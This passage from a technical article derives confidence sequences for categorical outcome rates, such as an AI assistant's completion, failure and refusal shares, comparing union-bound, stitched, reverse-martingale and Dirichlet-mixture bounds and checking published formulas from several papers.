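(13.13 + 3.00 + 13.82)/1,000 = 0.0299,

up from 0.0161. With the shares 6δ/(π²n²) the result is 0.0304. Agrawal's radius triples, from 0.0077 to 0.0238. The evaluator can no longer reject the candidate p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), whose divergence is 0.0227.

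Much of this increase in the radius comes from covering sample sizes at which nobody would stop. Size 1 receives half of δ, and the first 99 sizes together receive 99% of it. An evaluator who commits to drawing no conclusions before run 100 can multiply the share of every size from 100 onward by 100, which lowers Agrawal's radius at n = 1,000 to 0.0187.

The growth with log n is harder to avoid. Suppose the shares decrease and have a finite sum. Then the sum of the shares between n/2 and n tends to zero as n grows. Each of these shares is at least δ_n, so δ_n eventually falls below δ/n. The added term is therefore at least log n in the long run for any such choice of shares. One more run after 1,000 moves the empirical distribution by at most 2/1,001 in L1 distance, so a failure at 1,000 runs and a failure at 1,001 nearly always occur together, but the union bound counts the probability of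 each in full.

### Stitching: one share for a whole epoch

The remedy is to assign a single share of δ to each group of neighbouring sample sizes. Let epoch j contain the sizes from 2^j to 2^(j+1) − 1, so that each epoch is twice as long as the one before, and give it the share δ/((j+1)(j+2)). These shares also add up to δ. For example, size 1,000 is in epoch 9, which covers sizes 512 to 1,023 and has the share δ/110.

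To keep the sum of the shares finite, the m-th item on the list gets a share of roughly 1/m², which adds a term of about 2 log m. When every sample size is an item, m equals n and the added term is 2 log n. When the items are doubling epochs, m is about log₂ n and the added term is about 2 log log₂ n. At n = 1,000, using doubling epochs reduces the added term from 13.8 to log 110 = 4.7. The reduction is from 27.6 to 6.0 at a million runs, and from 41.4 to 6.8 at a billion. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (Balsubramani, 2026) describes the iterated logarithm as the result of spreading a finite budget of detection power over infinitely many timescales.

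Howard and colleagues call this construction stitching, because it joins one bound per epoch into a bound for all n. It requires a maximal inequality, which limits the probability that a process exceeds a level anywhere in an epoch. Ville's inequality is one example, but it applies to supermartingales, and it is hard to build a useful one from the KL divergence. By convexity, each run with outcome i raises n · KL(p̂_n‖p) by at most log(1/p_i), so subtracting a large enough amount per run produces a supermartingale. But the average of log(1/p_i) is the entropy of p, which is 0.80 for p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the resulting radius stays at or above 0.80 however many runs the evaluator adds.

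### Reading the runs backwards

Manole and Ramdas solve the problem by considering the runs in reverse order. Suppose someone, whom they call an "amnesic oracle", knows that the first 1,000 runs contained 700 completions, 200 failures and 100 refusals, and knows every later run, but has forgotten the order of the first 1,000. To the oracle, run 1,000 is equally likely to have been any of the 1,000 outcomes. Removing it leaves (699, 200, 100) with probability 0.7, (700, 199, 100) with probability 0.2 and (700, 200, 99) with probability 0.1. The shares after 999 runs therefore average exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

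The KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so its average over these three possibilities is at least its value at the average:

E[KL(p̂_n‖p) | p̂_(n+1), p̂_(n+2), …] ≥ KL(p̂_(n+1)‖p).

A process with this property is a reverse submartingale, meaning its expected value never decreases going back in time. The argument uses only the convexity of the KL divergence, so it also covers the L1 error.

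Now fix a size m and read the runs backwards, from some large N down to m. For any λ > 0, exp(λm · KL(p̂_n‖p)) is also a reverse submartingale, because the exponential is convex and increasing. Doob's inequality bounds the probability that a nonnegative submartingale reaches a given level during a finite stretch by its expected value at the end of the stretch, divided by that level. In reversed time the end is m. Letting N grow without limit gives

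P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε for some n ≥ m) ≤ exp(−λmε) · E[exp(λm · KL(p̂_m‖p))].

The right side is the bound Markov's inequality gives for the single size m. Any fixed-size bound with a proof of this kind, including Agrawal's, therefore also holds for every later size, with the same radius and failure probability. If the evaluator doesn't look at the results before run 1,000, the radius 0.0077 is valid at run 1,000 and at every later run.

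But that radius does not shrink, so the evaluator starts again each time the number of runs doubles. Throughout epoch j, the evaluator uses the fixed-size radius for 2^j runs at error level δ/((j+1)(j+2)). For the L1 error, the same reversal applies to the observed share of each of the six sets of outcomes in Weissman's bound. The table compares the results at n = 1,000, using Agrawal's bound for the KL radii and Weissman's for the L1 radii.

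| How the evaluator spends δ = 0.05 | KL radius | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| All on n = 1,000 | 0.0077 | 0.098 |
| Every size from 1 | 0.0238 | 0.193 |
| Every size from 100 | 0.0187 | 0.167 |
| Doubling epochs from 1 | 0.0264 | 0.193 |
| Doubling epochs from 100 | 0.0144 | 0.139 |

Doubling epochs that start at size 1 don't help at n = 1,000, because the radius there is still the one for 512 runs. They do help at the start of that epoch, where n = 512 and the KL radius is 0.0264, compared with 0.0435 when every size gets its own share of δ. From 4,096 runs onward, they give the smaller KL radius at every size. If the epochs start at size 100 instead, n = 1,000 falls early in the epoch from 800 to 1,599, which receives δ/20, and the evaluator can once again reject the candidate.

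### The published bounds for KL and total variation

Manole and Ramdas state their result for the KL divergence, Proposition 18, with a smooth radius instead of steps:

γ_n = (2/(λ_n n)) · log(G(2λ_n) · ℓ(log₂ n)/δ).

Here G is Guo and Richardson's polynomial for ⌊n/2⌋ samples, and the λ_n are numbers between 0 and 1/2 that the user chooses so that γ_n decreases. The function ℓ sets the epoch shares δ/ℓ(j), and the sum of 1/ℓ(j) over j = 1, 2, … must not exceed 1. A typical choice is ℓ(j) = π²j²/6. By the proposition, the probability that KL(p̂_n‖p) ever reaches γ_n is at most δ.

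If we use this ℓ, the best λ_n, and Agrawal's simpler expression in place of G, the radius at n = 1,000 is 0.056. The proof gives the same guarantee for half that radius, 0.028, so the leading factor of 2 is unnecessary. Even 0.028 is larger than the 0.0238 from the plain union bound, because the smooth formula uses n/2 as the effective sample size throughout.

Their Corollary 19 treats the total variation distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance stays below

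√(k/(πn)) + 2(2k/n)^(3/4) + √((2/n)(log ℓ(log₂ n) + log(1/δ)))

at every n. The first two terms bound the expected distance after half as many samples, and the last covers the fluctuations around it. In the running example they are 0.031, 0.043 and 0.127, which add up to 0.201. The bound on the L1 error is twice that, 0.40, more than double the 0.193 from the plain union bound. Part of the excess comes from the last term. One run can change the total variation distance by at most 1/n, and the standard inequality for such functions (McDiarmid's) allows half the variance factor that the proof uses. With that correction the L1 bound is still 0.33. The strength of the method is its generality, since it converts fixed-size bounds for any convex divergence, and a user with a sharper fixed-size bound can insert it directly.

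### Recovering the factor of two

For the L1 error, Howard and colleagues avoid most of the loss within epochs by working forwards. Let S_n be the number of runs that fall in a set A, minus its expected value. For any λ > 0, exp(λS_n − λ²n/8) is a test supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality S_n stays below the straight line log(1/δ)/λ + λn/8 for all n with probability at least 1 − δ. Each line is tight only near one sample size, so they use a different line in each epoch, with λ tuned to the geometric mean of the epoch's endpoints, and bound these lines from above with a smooth curve. For doubling epochs, the curve is 1.5% higher than the fixed-size Hoeffding bound for the same share of the error probability.

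The method gives an L1 radius of 0.141 at n = 1,000 when applied to the six sets with epochs starting at size 1. Manole and Ramdas estimate that their intervals for a mean are only 1.1 times as wide as those of Howard and colleagues. In that estimate they evaluate the constant (2^(1/4) + 2^(−1/4))/√2 as 1.8, but it is 1.44, so the factor is 1.39.

The KL divergence also has a forward route, through the hindsight sceptic's wealth, exp(n · KL(p̂_n‖p)). Keeping q = p̂_n for one more run would be a fair bet, and choosing again with hindsight does at least as well, so the wealth is an ordinary submartingale. Manole and Ramdas prove a forward property of this kind for the L1 error and know of no general result for other divergences, but this special case is enough here. If W_N is the expected hindsight wealth after N runs, Doob's inequality gives

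P(n · KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ x for some n ≤ N) ≤ W_N · exp(−x).

For three outcomes and N = 1,000, W_N is 1,040, the factor from the previous section. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives x = 9.94. An evaluator who caps the evaluation at 1,000 runs can therefore use the radius 9.94/n at every n up to 1,000. At n = 1,000 the radius is 0.0099, the same as the factor gives for a single look.

Without a ceiling, the evaluator applies the inequality once per epoch. For the epoch from 512 to 1,023, W_1023 is 1,064 and the share is δ/110, which gives x = 14.67. The radius at n = 1,000 is then 0.0147. This radius nearly matches the best KL radius in the table for unlimited sampling, and the bound holds from the first run.

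A bound with a slower growth rate can still give a wider interval at the sample sizes people use. Howard and colleagues recommend their stitched formula only where a simple closed form is vital. In their comparison, averaging over λ gave a tighter bound across about three orders of magnitude in sample size, even though that bound grows faster, with log n.

### Shares that do not add up

Stitched formulas are easy to misstate, because a missing exponent inside a double logarithm barely changes the numbers. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, samples answers to a question until a confidence interval shows that the model's hallucination rate on it is below or above a permitted level. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus

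r_n = √(log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)).

Mohandas states that the bound covers the true rate at all n simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and credits it to Howard and colleagues without deriving it.

To check such a formula, compute the error share that it spends at the start of each epoch and see whether the shares have a finite sum. At n = 2^j, log₂(2n) is j + 1, and Hoeffding's inequality for both sides gives

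2 · exp(−2n r_n²) = δ/(j+1).

The shares are δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on. The first two sum to more than δ, and the series diverges. A valid stitched bound needs shares that fall faster, such as δ/((j+1)(j+2)).

A divergent sum shows that the union bound cannot prove the claim, but the claim might still be true, since Hoeffding's inequality overstates the error. The law of the iterated logarithm does not settle the question either, because r_n has the same leading growth as the law's own boundary. A sharper criterion, the Kolmogorov–Erdős–Petrowski test, does settle it. Einmahl (2021), in *Feller's upper-lower class test in Euclidean space*, states the test for sums S_n of independent, identically distributed variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, under a condition that all bounded variables satisfy. For an increasing sequence φ_n, |S_n| eventually stays below σ√n · φ_n with probability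 1 if the sum

Σ_n φ_n · exp(−φ_n²/2)/n

is finite. If the sum is infinite, |S_n| exceeds that level infinitely often with probability 1.

When the true rate is 1/2, σ is also 1/2 and the radius r_n corresponds to φ_n = √(2 log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)). Then exp(−φ_n²/2) equals δ/(2 log₂(2n)), and the terms of the sum are at least a constant times 1/(n log n), so the sum diverges. The interval therefore misses a true rate of 1/2 infinitely often with probability 1, for any δ, and the stated guarantee is false. For rates close enough to 1/2, the probability of at least one miss also exceeds δ. Rates far from 1/2 have a smaller variance, so the radius has some slack there.

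Balsubramani gives the exact threshold for the missing term. If φ_n²/2 = log log n + c · log log log n, the bound can hold only if c > 3/2. Of that 3/2, 1 is needed because the sum of 1/(n log n) diverges, and the other 1/2 comes from the factor φ_n in the test. The formula in Mohandas has c = 0, which is below the threshold.

The failure can take a very long time to appear. For a true rate of 1/2 and δ = 0.05, a Brownian-motion approximation gives a probability below 10% of a miss within the first trillion samples. Simulations of ordinary length would probably not reveal the error, which is a good reason to check the shares on paper.

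A valid replacement costs little. The closed form of Howard and colleagues, adapted to a rate, has the radius

0.85 · √((log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/δ))/n).

Their introduction gives 5.2 instead of 10.4 for a two-sided interval, but 5.2 is the constant for the one-sided bound. Covering both sides requires δ/2 for each, which doubles the constant. At δ = 0.05, this radius requires 24 consecutive valid answers to show that a hallucination rate is at most 0.4, while the formula in Mohandas requires 17.

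The experiments in Mohandas, which stop at 40 samples, provide no evidence for the formula because their sample counts are incompatible with it. With a permitted rate of 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 17 samples to certify a question as safe and at least 7 to certify it as unsafe. Mohandas reports an average of 9.3 samples for the easy questions, all certified as safe, and 6.1 for the hard ones, all certified as unsafe.

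## Extending the bound to every sample size with a mixture of likelihoods

The method of mixtures keeps δ whole and divides the sceptic's opening dollar, whereas a union bound divides δ among the sample sizes. Before the first run, the sceptic divides the dollar among all possible distributions q and bets each part as if its q were the true distribution. Whatever shares eventually appear, some of the dollar was bet on distributions close to them, and those bets end up holding most of the sceptic's money.

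In the running example this gives a KL radius of 0.0095 after 1,000 runs, and the guarantee holds from the first run onward. The best radius from the previous section was 0.0144, and Agrawal's bound for a single look gives 0.0077.

### A test martingale made of many bets

Let n_i be the number of runs with outcome i. A dollar that bets on a fixed q against the candidate p grows to the product of (q_i/p_i)^(n_i) over the outcomes, and the first section showed that this wealth is a test martingale if p is true. If the sceptic spreads the dollar over all q with density w(q), the total wealth is

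M_n(p) = ∫ Π_i (q_i/p_i)^(n_i) · w(q) dq.

This is the likelihood of the data averaged over all q, divided by the likelihood under p. It starts at 1 because w integrates to 1. If p is true, the expected next value of each part equals its present value. The same then holds for their sum, M_n(p), so it is a test martingale. This holds for any density w that the sceptic fixes before the first run.

The most convenient choice is a Dirichlet density, which is proportional to the product of q_i^(α_i − 1) for positive numbers α_1, …, α_k. If every α_i is 1, the density is constant and all distributions receive equal weight. As the runs come in, money moves from the parts that predicted badly to those that predicted well. After n runs, the parts together stake the fraction

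(n_i + α_i)/(n + α_1 + … + α_k)

of the current wealth on outcome i. The α_i therefore act like runs that the sceptic imagines having seen already. This rule also gives a proof of the martingale property without an integral. The next run multiplies the wealth by the stake on its outcome divided by p_i, and the expected value of this factor is the sum of the stakes, which is 1.

Suppose the first four runs are done, done, failed and done, and the sceptic bets with uniform weights against p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15).

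| Run | Outcome | Stake on it | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | done | 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 2 | done | 2/4 | 0.833 | 0.463 |
| 3 | failed | 1/5 | 0.800 | 0.370 |
| 4 | done | 3/6 | 0.833 | 0.309 |

The sceptic loses money at first because the uniform weights start with equal stakes on all three outcomes, which predicts worse than the candidate does. After 1,000 runs with the counts (700, 200, 100), the dollar has grown to about 11 million dollars. A sceptic who could pick q with hindsight would have seven billion dollars, 674 times as much. The mixture earns less by that factor because its bets are made without knowing the shares in advance, as a fair game requires.

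### The number of types returns

With uniform weights, we can compute the integral with the dots and bars from the method of types. If we throw k − 1 bars and n dots at random onto a line of length 1, the bars cut the line into k pieces whose lengths form a uniformly distributed q. Each dot lands in piece i with probability q_i, so the dots behave like n runs from a randomly chosen distribution. All orders of the n + k − 1 symbols are equally likely, and each order corresponds to one type, so every type has the same probability averaged over all q, 1/C(n+k−1, k−1).

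All sequences of the same type are equally likely under the average and also under p. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore the ratio of the two probabilities of the type:

M_n(p) = 1 / (C(n+k−1, k−1) · P_p(observed counts)).

In the table above, n is 4 and there are C(6, 2) = 15 types. The counts (3, 1, 0) have probability 4 × 0.6³ × 0.25 = 0.216 under the candidate, so 1/(15 × 0.216) = 0.309, as before.

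The rest takes two lines. The method of types showed that P_p(observed counts) is at most exp(−n · KL(p̂_n‖p)), so

M_n(p) ≥ exp(n · KL(p̂_n‖p)) / C(n+k−1, k−1).

By Ville's inequality, M_n(p) stays below 1/δ at every n with probability at least 1 − δ if p is true. On that event,

n · KL(p̂_n‖p) < log C(n+k−1, k−1) + log(1/δ) for all n ≥ 1.

This is the same radius that the method of types gave for one sample size fixed in advance. In the running example it is 0.0161, compared with 0.0299 for the union bound over sample sizes. An evaluator who has been using the types bound for a single look could have looked after every run without increasing the radius.

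The bound extends to every sample size without becoming looser because the fixed-size argument overstated the total probability of the types, and the extension uses up that slack. The mixture argument uses the number of types only once, to bound the sceptic's wealth from below, and Ville's inequality then gives the same guarantee for all times together that Markov's inequality gives for one. Ryu's lecture notes, *Proving Sanov's Bound via Minimax Redundancy* (2025), take the same two steps for general betting strategies, first with Markov's inequality and then with Ville's, and describe the second guarantee as coming "almost for free". The definition of the confidence set displayed in those notes has the inequality reversed and omits a logarithm.

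### The rounder form of Jonsson and colleagues

Many papers on reinforcement learning use a slightly weaker version of this bound. Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, needed it for an algorithm that simulates the consequences of possible actions and decides for itself when it has simulated enough. The next state after an action is a categorical variable, and the algorithm's stopping rule depends on the estimates, so a bound for a fixed n would not do. Their Proposition 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n ≥ 1,

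n · KL(p̂_n‖p) ≤ log(1/δ) + (k−1) · log(e(1 + n/(k−1))).

To derive it from the previous bound, we only have to simplify the number of types. Let N = n + k − 1. If a coin lands heads with probability (k−1)/N, the probability of exactly k − 1 heads in N tosses is at most 1. Written out, this gives

C(N, k−1) ≤ (N/(k−1))^(k−1) · (N/n)^n.

The first factor is (1 + n/(k−1))^(k−1). The second is (1 + (k−1)/n)^n, which is at most e^(k−1) because 1 + x ≤ e^x. Together they give

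C(n+k−1, k−1) ≤ (e(1 + n/(k−1)))^(k−1),

and therefore

M_n(p) ≥ exp(n · KL(p̂_n‖p)) · (e(1 + n/(k−1)))^(−(k−1)).

Jonsson and colleagues omit the minus sign from the last exponent in the corresponding line of their proof. This must be an error, because without the minus sign M_n would be greater than 1 for every possible set of data, but its expected value is 1. The proposition is still correct and follows from the version with the minus sign.

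In the running example, the rounder form of Jonsson and colleagues gives a radius of 0.0174, compared with 0.0161 from the exact count and 0.0168 from the cruder count (n+1)^(k−1). With four or more outcomes and at least 19 runs, however, their form gives a smaller radius than the cruder count. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) and *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (2022) both reproduce the proposition for their own algorithms.

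The experiments by Jonsson and colleagues do not test the bound, because they use thresholds much smaller than the theoretical ones. In the simplest setting, with five actions, two possible next states and a horizon of six steps, the theoretical threshold on n · KL is about 16 higher than the one used. Most of the difference is a correction for the number of situations that the algorithm tracks at once. The algorithm still stayed within its permitted error in all 200 simulations, so the theoretical thresholds were very cautious for these problems.

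Their Proposition 2 covers scores between 0 and 1, such as partial credit for a task. If μ is the true mean score and μ̂_n the observed mean, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n,

n · KL(μ̂_n‖μ) ≤ log(1/δ) + log(e(1 + n)),

where the divergence is between two-outcome distributions with rates μ̂_n and μ. A sceptic who believes in the rate q multiplies the wealth by (q/μ)^x · ((1−q)/(1−μ))^(1−x) after a score of x. This factor is a weighted geometric mean, so it is at most the arithmetic mean x · q/μ + (1−x) · (1−q)/(1−μ), whose expected value is 1. The wealth is therefore a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality still applies.

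Fractional scores have no types to count, so they need a different argument. For any t between 0 and 1, the rates q that satisfy both q ≥ (1−t)μ̂_n and 1 − q ≥ (1−t)(1−μ̂_n) form an interval of length t. The likelihood at each of these rates is at least (1−t)^n times the likelihood at μ̂_n. Averaging (1−t)^n over t gives 1/(n+1), so the mixture with uniform weights is at least 1/(n+1) times the likelihood at μ̂_n, and the e in the proposition is unnecessary.

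### The exact confidence set

The KL ball is a simplification. The set that Ville's inequality actually provides is

C_n = {p : M_n(p) < 1/δ},

and with uniform weights a candidate p belongs to it if

P_p(observed counts) > δ / C(n+k−1, k−1).

After 1,000 runs, the evaluator keeps every candidate distribution that gives the counts (700, 200, 100) a probability above 0.05/501,501, or about one in ten million.

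The KL ball is larger because, like the method of types, it replaces P_p̂(observed counts) with 1. If we keep the true value, about 1/743 here, the condition becomes

n · KL(p̂_n‖p) < log C(n+k−1, k−1) + log(1/δ) + log P_p̂(observed counts).

The right side is 13.13 + 3.00 − 6.61 = 9.51, so the exact set is also a KL ball, with a radius of 0.0095 instead of 0.0161. The radius now depends on the observed counts as well as on n, but the evaluator knows those counts. If the observed shares stay at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the evaluator can reject the candidate (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) after about 375 runs with the exact set and after about 675 with the larger ball. The sceptic who happened to bet on the right q from the start needed about 130 runs.

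Lindon and Malek built their multinomial test on this set. They describe M_n as a Bayes factor, the factor by which the data should change a Bayesian's odds between "p is the given distribution" and "p is some other distribution, drawn from the Dirichlet density". They trace the formula to a 1967 paper by Good. The guarantee holds whether or not anyone believes the Dirichlet density, because it concerns only how often the true p is rejected. Lindon and Malek also give a sequential p-value, the reciprocal of the largest M_n so far, which the user can compare with δ at any time.

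They prove that (1/n) · log M_n converges to the KL divergence from the true distribution to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, this limit is positive, so the test eventually rejects the hypothesis with probability 1.

In their example, the true probabilities are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and the hypothesis is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). In one simulated stream, the test rejects the hypothesis at n = 144 and at every later n, because the p-value can never rise. This rejection came early. The divergence is 0.0231 per observation, so even a sceptic who knew the true probabilities would need about 130 observations if the evidence grew at its average rate. With uniform weights, a stream whose shares exactly matched the true probabilities would need about 360. An evaluator planning a budget should use 360.

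The set C_n is convex because the log-likelihood is concave in p. Lindon and Malek find limits for a single outcome by minimizing and maximizing p_i over the set, which is a standard convex optimization problem. The limits for all outcomes hold simultaneously.

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Universal Inference*, note that a set of this form has valid coverage at a fixed sample size for any statistical model and any weights. They mention it only in passing because the integral is intractable in the difficult models they study. But for a categorical distribution with Dirichlet weights, the integral is a ratio of factorials.

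### Other weights

Uniform weights work less well when some outcomes almost never happen, because the sceptic puts too little of the dollar on distributions that make those outcomes rare. For example, if the assistant completes all 1,000 tasks, P_p̂(observed counts) is 1 and the exact set is no smaller than the types ball.

The standard remedy sets every α_i to 1/2, which moves weight towards the edges. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed this choice in 1981 for data compression, where the task of predicting the next symbol is mathematically the same as the sceptic's task of betting on it. With these weights, the sceptic falls furthest behind the hindsight bettor when all runs have the same outcome. The factor is then

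Γ(n + k/2) · Γ(1/2) / (Γ(k/2) · Γ(n + 1/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For three outcomes the expression reduces to 2n + 1. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

n · KL(p̂_n‖p) < log(2n + 1) + log(1/δ) for all n ≥ 1 and k = 3.

At n = 1,000, this radius is 0.0106 for any counts. For general k, the factor grows as n^((k−1)/2), while the number of types grows as n^(k−1), so the weights of 1/2 halve the coefficient of log n in the worst case.

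For shares well away from the edges, the radii from the two choices of weights differ much less. With the counts (700, 200, 100), the weights of 1/2 give a radius of 0.0099, slightly larger than the 0.0095 from uniform weights. With three outcomes and many runs, the weights of 1/2 give the smaller set whenever the product of the three observed shares is below about 0.0063. That product is 0.014 in the running example. For the shares (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) it is 0.0019, and the weights of 1/2 give a radius of 0.0099, compared with 0.0105 from uniform weights.

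An evaluator who already has a good estimate of the result can get an even smaller radius. Suppose a previous version of the assistant had the shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the evaluator gives these the weight of 100 runs by setting α = (70, 20, 10). If the new version produces the same shares, the radius is 0.0054, smaller than the radius of any guaranteed fixed-size bound in the earlier table. The table below shows what happens when the estimate is wrong.

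| Weights, chosen before the first run | Counts (700, 200, 100) | Counts (1,000, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all α_i = 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0161 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov, all α_i = 1/2 | 0.0099 | 0.0106 |
| 100 imagined runs at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.0054 | 0.0797 |
| 100 imagined runs at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.0133 | 0.1374 |

Every row guarantees 95% coverage at all sample sizes, and a bad guess only makes the set larger. The evaluator must choose the row before seeing the counts, because choosing afterward would bring back the hindsight that the mixture was meant to remove. An evaluator who can't decide between two rows can split the opening dollar equally between them. The combined wealth is then at least half of what the better row would have reached with the whole dollar, so splitting adds at most log 2 to n · KL, or 0.0007 to the radius.

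Lindon and Malek also use concentrated weights to test a single hypothesis, such as the planned split of users between the arms of an experiment. They centre the weights on the hypothesis because they expect any departure from it to be small. In the running example, with 100 imagined runs centred on the candidate (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the test rejects it after about 255 runs instead of 375. An evaluator can build a whole confidence set this way, with separate weights for each candidate, because each candidate has its own martingale, but the usual proof that the set is convex no longer applies.

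### Any honest betting strategy will do

In *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors*, Ryu and Wornell (2024) start from betting and treat the mixture as one strategy among many. They imagine repeated races between k horses, in which a dollar bet on horse i pays 1/p_i dollars if it wins. Before each race, the gambler divides all their money among the horses. If p gives the true chances of winning, the game is fair however the gambler divides the money, so any strategy that uses only past results yields a test martingale and hence a confidence sequence.

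This allows strategies that no Dirichlet density describes. An evaluator could set the stakes by hand or take them from a statistical model of earlier evaluations. The quality of the predictions determines how fast the confidence set shrinks but does not affect its coverage.

At a fixed n, the gambler can best protect against the hindsight bettor by giving each sequence a probability proportional to its likelihood under its own p̂_n. For three outcomes and 1,000 runs, the gambler then finishes behind the hindsight bettor by a factor of 1,040 whatever the counts, the same factor that appeared in Guo and Richardson's bound at λ = 1. However, the right stakes for the first few races depend on how many races will follow, so the gambler would have to know n in advance. The weights of 1/2 come close without that knowledge. With them, the gambler finishes behind by a factor of about 1,000 for counts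 away from the edges and 2,001 at the corners.

Ryu and Wornell use the weights of 1/2 in simulations with three to five outcomes, 100 observations and 100 repetitions. They measure the volume of the confidence set as a share of all possible distributions. Their sets are almost always smaller than those from the method of types with the crude count (n+1)^k, and for small k they are about as small as those from the bound of Mardia and colleagues, even though both of these methods hold only at a fixed sample size. Separate Clopper–Pearson intervals, the standard exact intervals for a single rate, give consistently smaller sets when corrected for the number of outcomes, but they also hold only at a fixed sample size.

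They also compare the joint set with separate betting intervals for the individual outcomes. The joint set is smaller at first, and its advantage grows with the number of outcomes. In some simulations the separate intervals catch up and appear to do better in the long run, probably because of the coefficient of log n. The joint set's penalty for estimating k − 1 free probabilities is (k−1)/2 · log n, and it applies in every direction. The penalty for each separate interval is only (1/2) · log n, plus log k to correct for using k intervals. In the running example, the bound on the two-outcome divergence for a single outcome is 0.0099 from the joint set and 0.0078 from separate intervals at δ/3 each.

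The correction for separate intervals can be slightly less conservative than a union bound. Ryu and Wornell average the k separate wealths and reject a candidate when the average reaches 1/δ. If any one wealth reaches k/δ, the average is at least 1/δ, so the resulting set is never larger than the union bound's.

### A time-uniform bound on the L1 error

Pinsker's inequality turns the types radius of 0.0161 into an L1 bound of √(2 × 0.0161) = 0.180. The exact set gives √(2 × 0.0095) = 0.138, and the largest L1 error in that set is 0.131. As with a fixed sample size, a direct argument gives a tighter bound than any of these.

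As before, it is enough to bound S_n, the number of runs in a set A of outcomes minus its expected value, for every A. The stitched bound used the supermartingale exp(λS_n − λ²n/8) with a different λ in each epoch. A mixture averages over all λ at once, positive and negative, and if the weights are normal with mean 0 and variance 4, the average is

exp(2S_n²/(n+1)) / √(n+1).

This is also a test supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ′ at every n with probability at least 1 − δ′. Solving for S_n gives

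|S_n| < √( ((n+1)/2) · log(√(n+1)/δ′) ) for all n.

It remains to cover all the sets A. If A contains too many runs, its complement contains too few by the same number, so a bound on |S_n| covers both. Leaving out the empty set and the full set, there are 2^(k−1) − 1 such pairs. If each pair receives an equal share of δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

L1 ≤ √( 2(n+1) · log( √(n+1) · (2^(k−1) − 1)/δ ) ) / n for all n ≥ 1.

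Three outcomes give three pairs, each consisting of one outcome and its complement. At n = 1,000 the bound is √(2 × 1,001 × log(31.64 × 3/0.05))/1,000 = 0.123, so the observed share of every outcome and group of outcomes is within 6.1 percentage points of its true probability. Weissman's bound is 0.098 for a single look, and its stitched version is 0.141.

The direct L1 bound is tighter than the one derived from the KL divergence because the number of outcomes and the number of looks contribute separate terms. Its square is roughly (2/n) · ((1/2) · log n + (k−1) · log 2 + log(1/δ)), where the log n term accounts for repeated looks. In the KL bound from the weights of 1/2, log n has the coefficient (k−1)/2, so that term grows with every additional outcome.

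*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) used the same identity over sets of outcomes to derive an earlier time-uniform L1 bound, with doubling epochs instead of a mixture. Other work in reinforcement learning applies Weissman's bound at each sample size and adds up the failure probabilities. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) does this up to a fixed number of episodes.

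The variance of 4 was a convenient choice, and an evaluator who knows roughly how many runs to expect can improve on it. With variance 4/r for some r > 0, the bound becomes

L1 ≤ √( (n+r) · log( (n+r)(2^(k−1) − 1)²/(rδ²) ) ) / n,

and r = 1 gives the earlier formula. Howard and colleagues derive the value of r that minimizes the bound at a planned sample size. For three outcomes, δ = 0.05 and a plan of 1,000 runs, it is about 94.

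| Runs | One look (Weissman) | Every look, r = 1 | Every look, r = 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.309 | 0.360 | 0.416 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.123 | 0.108 |
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.036 |

With r = 94, being able to check after every run makes the bound only about 10% looser at the planned sample size. The planned size need not be accurate. For a single mean at δ = 0.05, Howard and colleagues calculate that the bound is about 3.0 standard deviations wide at the planned size and 3.6 at a hundred times that size. They advise choosing a planned size on the low side, because the bound worsens slowly above the planned size and faster below it.

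Like Weissman's original bound, this one treats every set as if its probability were 1/2. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the variance term 1/4 for a single rate with a smaller quantity that depends on the rate, and keeps the same normal mixture. The same replacement works here if the evaluator tests each candidate p separately. The L1 radius is then multiplied by √(2/φ(π)), with φ and π as in Weissman's sharper bound. For a candidate p with a 99% completion rate, the radius at n = 1,000 with r = 1 falls from 0.123 to 0.080.

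## Choosing a bound for the number of categories and samples at hand

With three outcomes and 1,000 runs, the exact mixture set was the best general-purpose KL bound for unlimited looks, and the direct bound was best for the L1 error. The ranking changes with k and n. The table below compares the bounds at δ = 0.05. KL radii shrink roughly as 1/n, so the KL columns show n times the radius, which is the threshold on n · KL(p̂_n‖p).

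The "union" column applies the method of types at every sample size, allotting error probability δ/(n(n+1)) to size n. The "ball" and "exact set" columns come from the mixture with uniform weights. The exact set depends on the observed shares, which are (0.7, 0.3) for two outcomes, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three, and equal for ten and fifty. "One look" is the baseline for an n fixed in advance, using the two-outcome bound for k = 2 and Agrawal's bound otherwise. The last two columns bound the L1 error. The first of them applies Pinsker's inequality to the exact set, and the second bounds the error directly, with r = 1.

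| k | n | Union | Ball | Exact set | One look | L1 from exact set | L1 direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0.321 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 23.7 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 37.5 | 14.5 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 0.0131 | 0.0132 |
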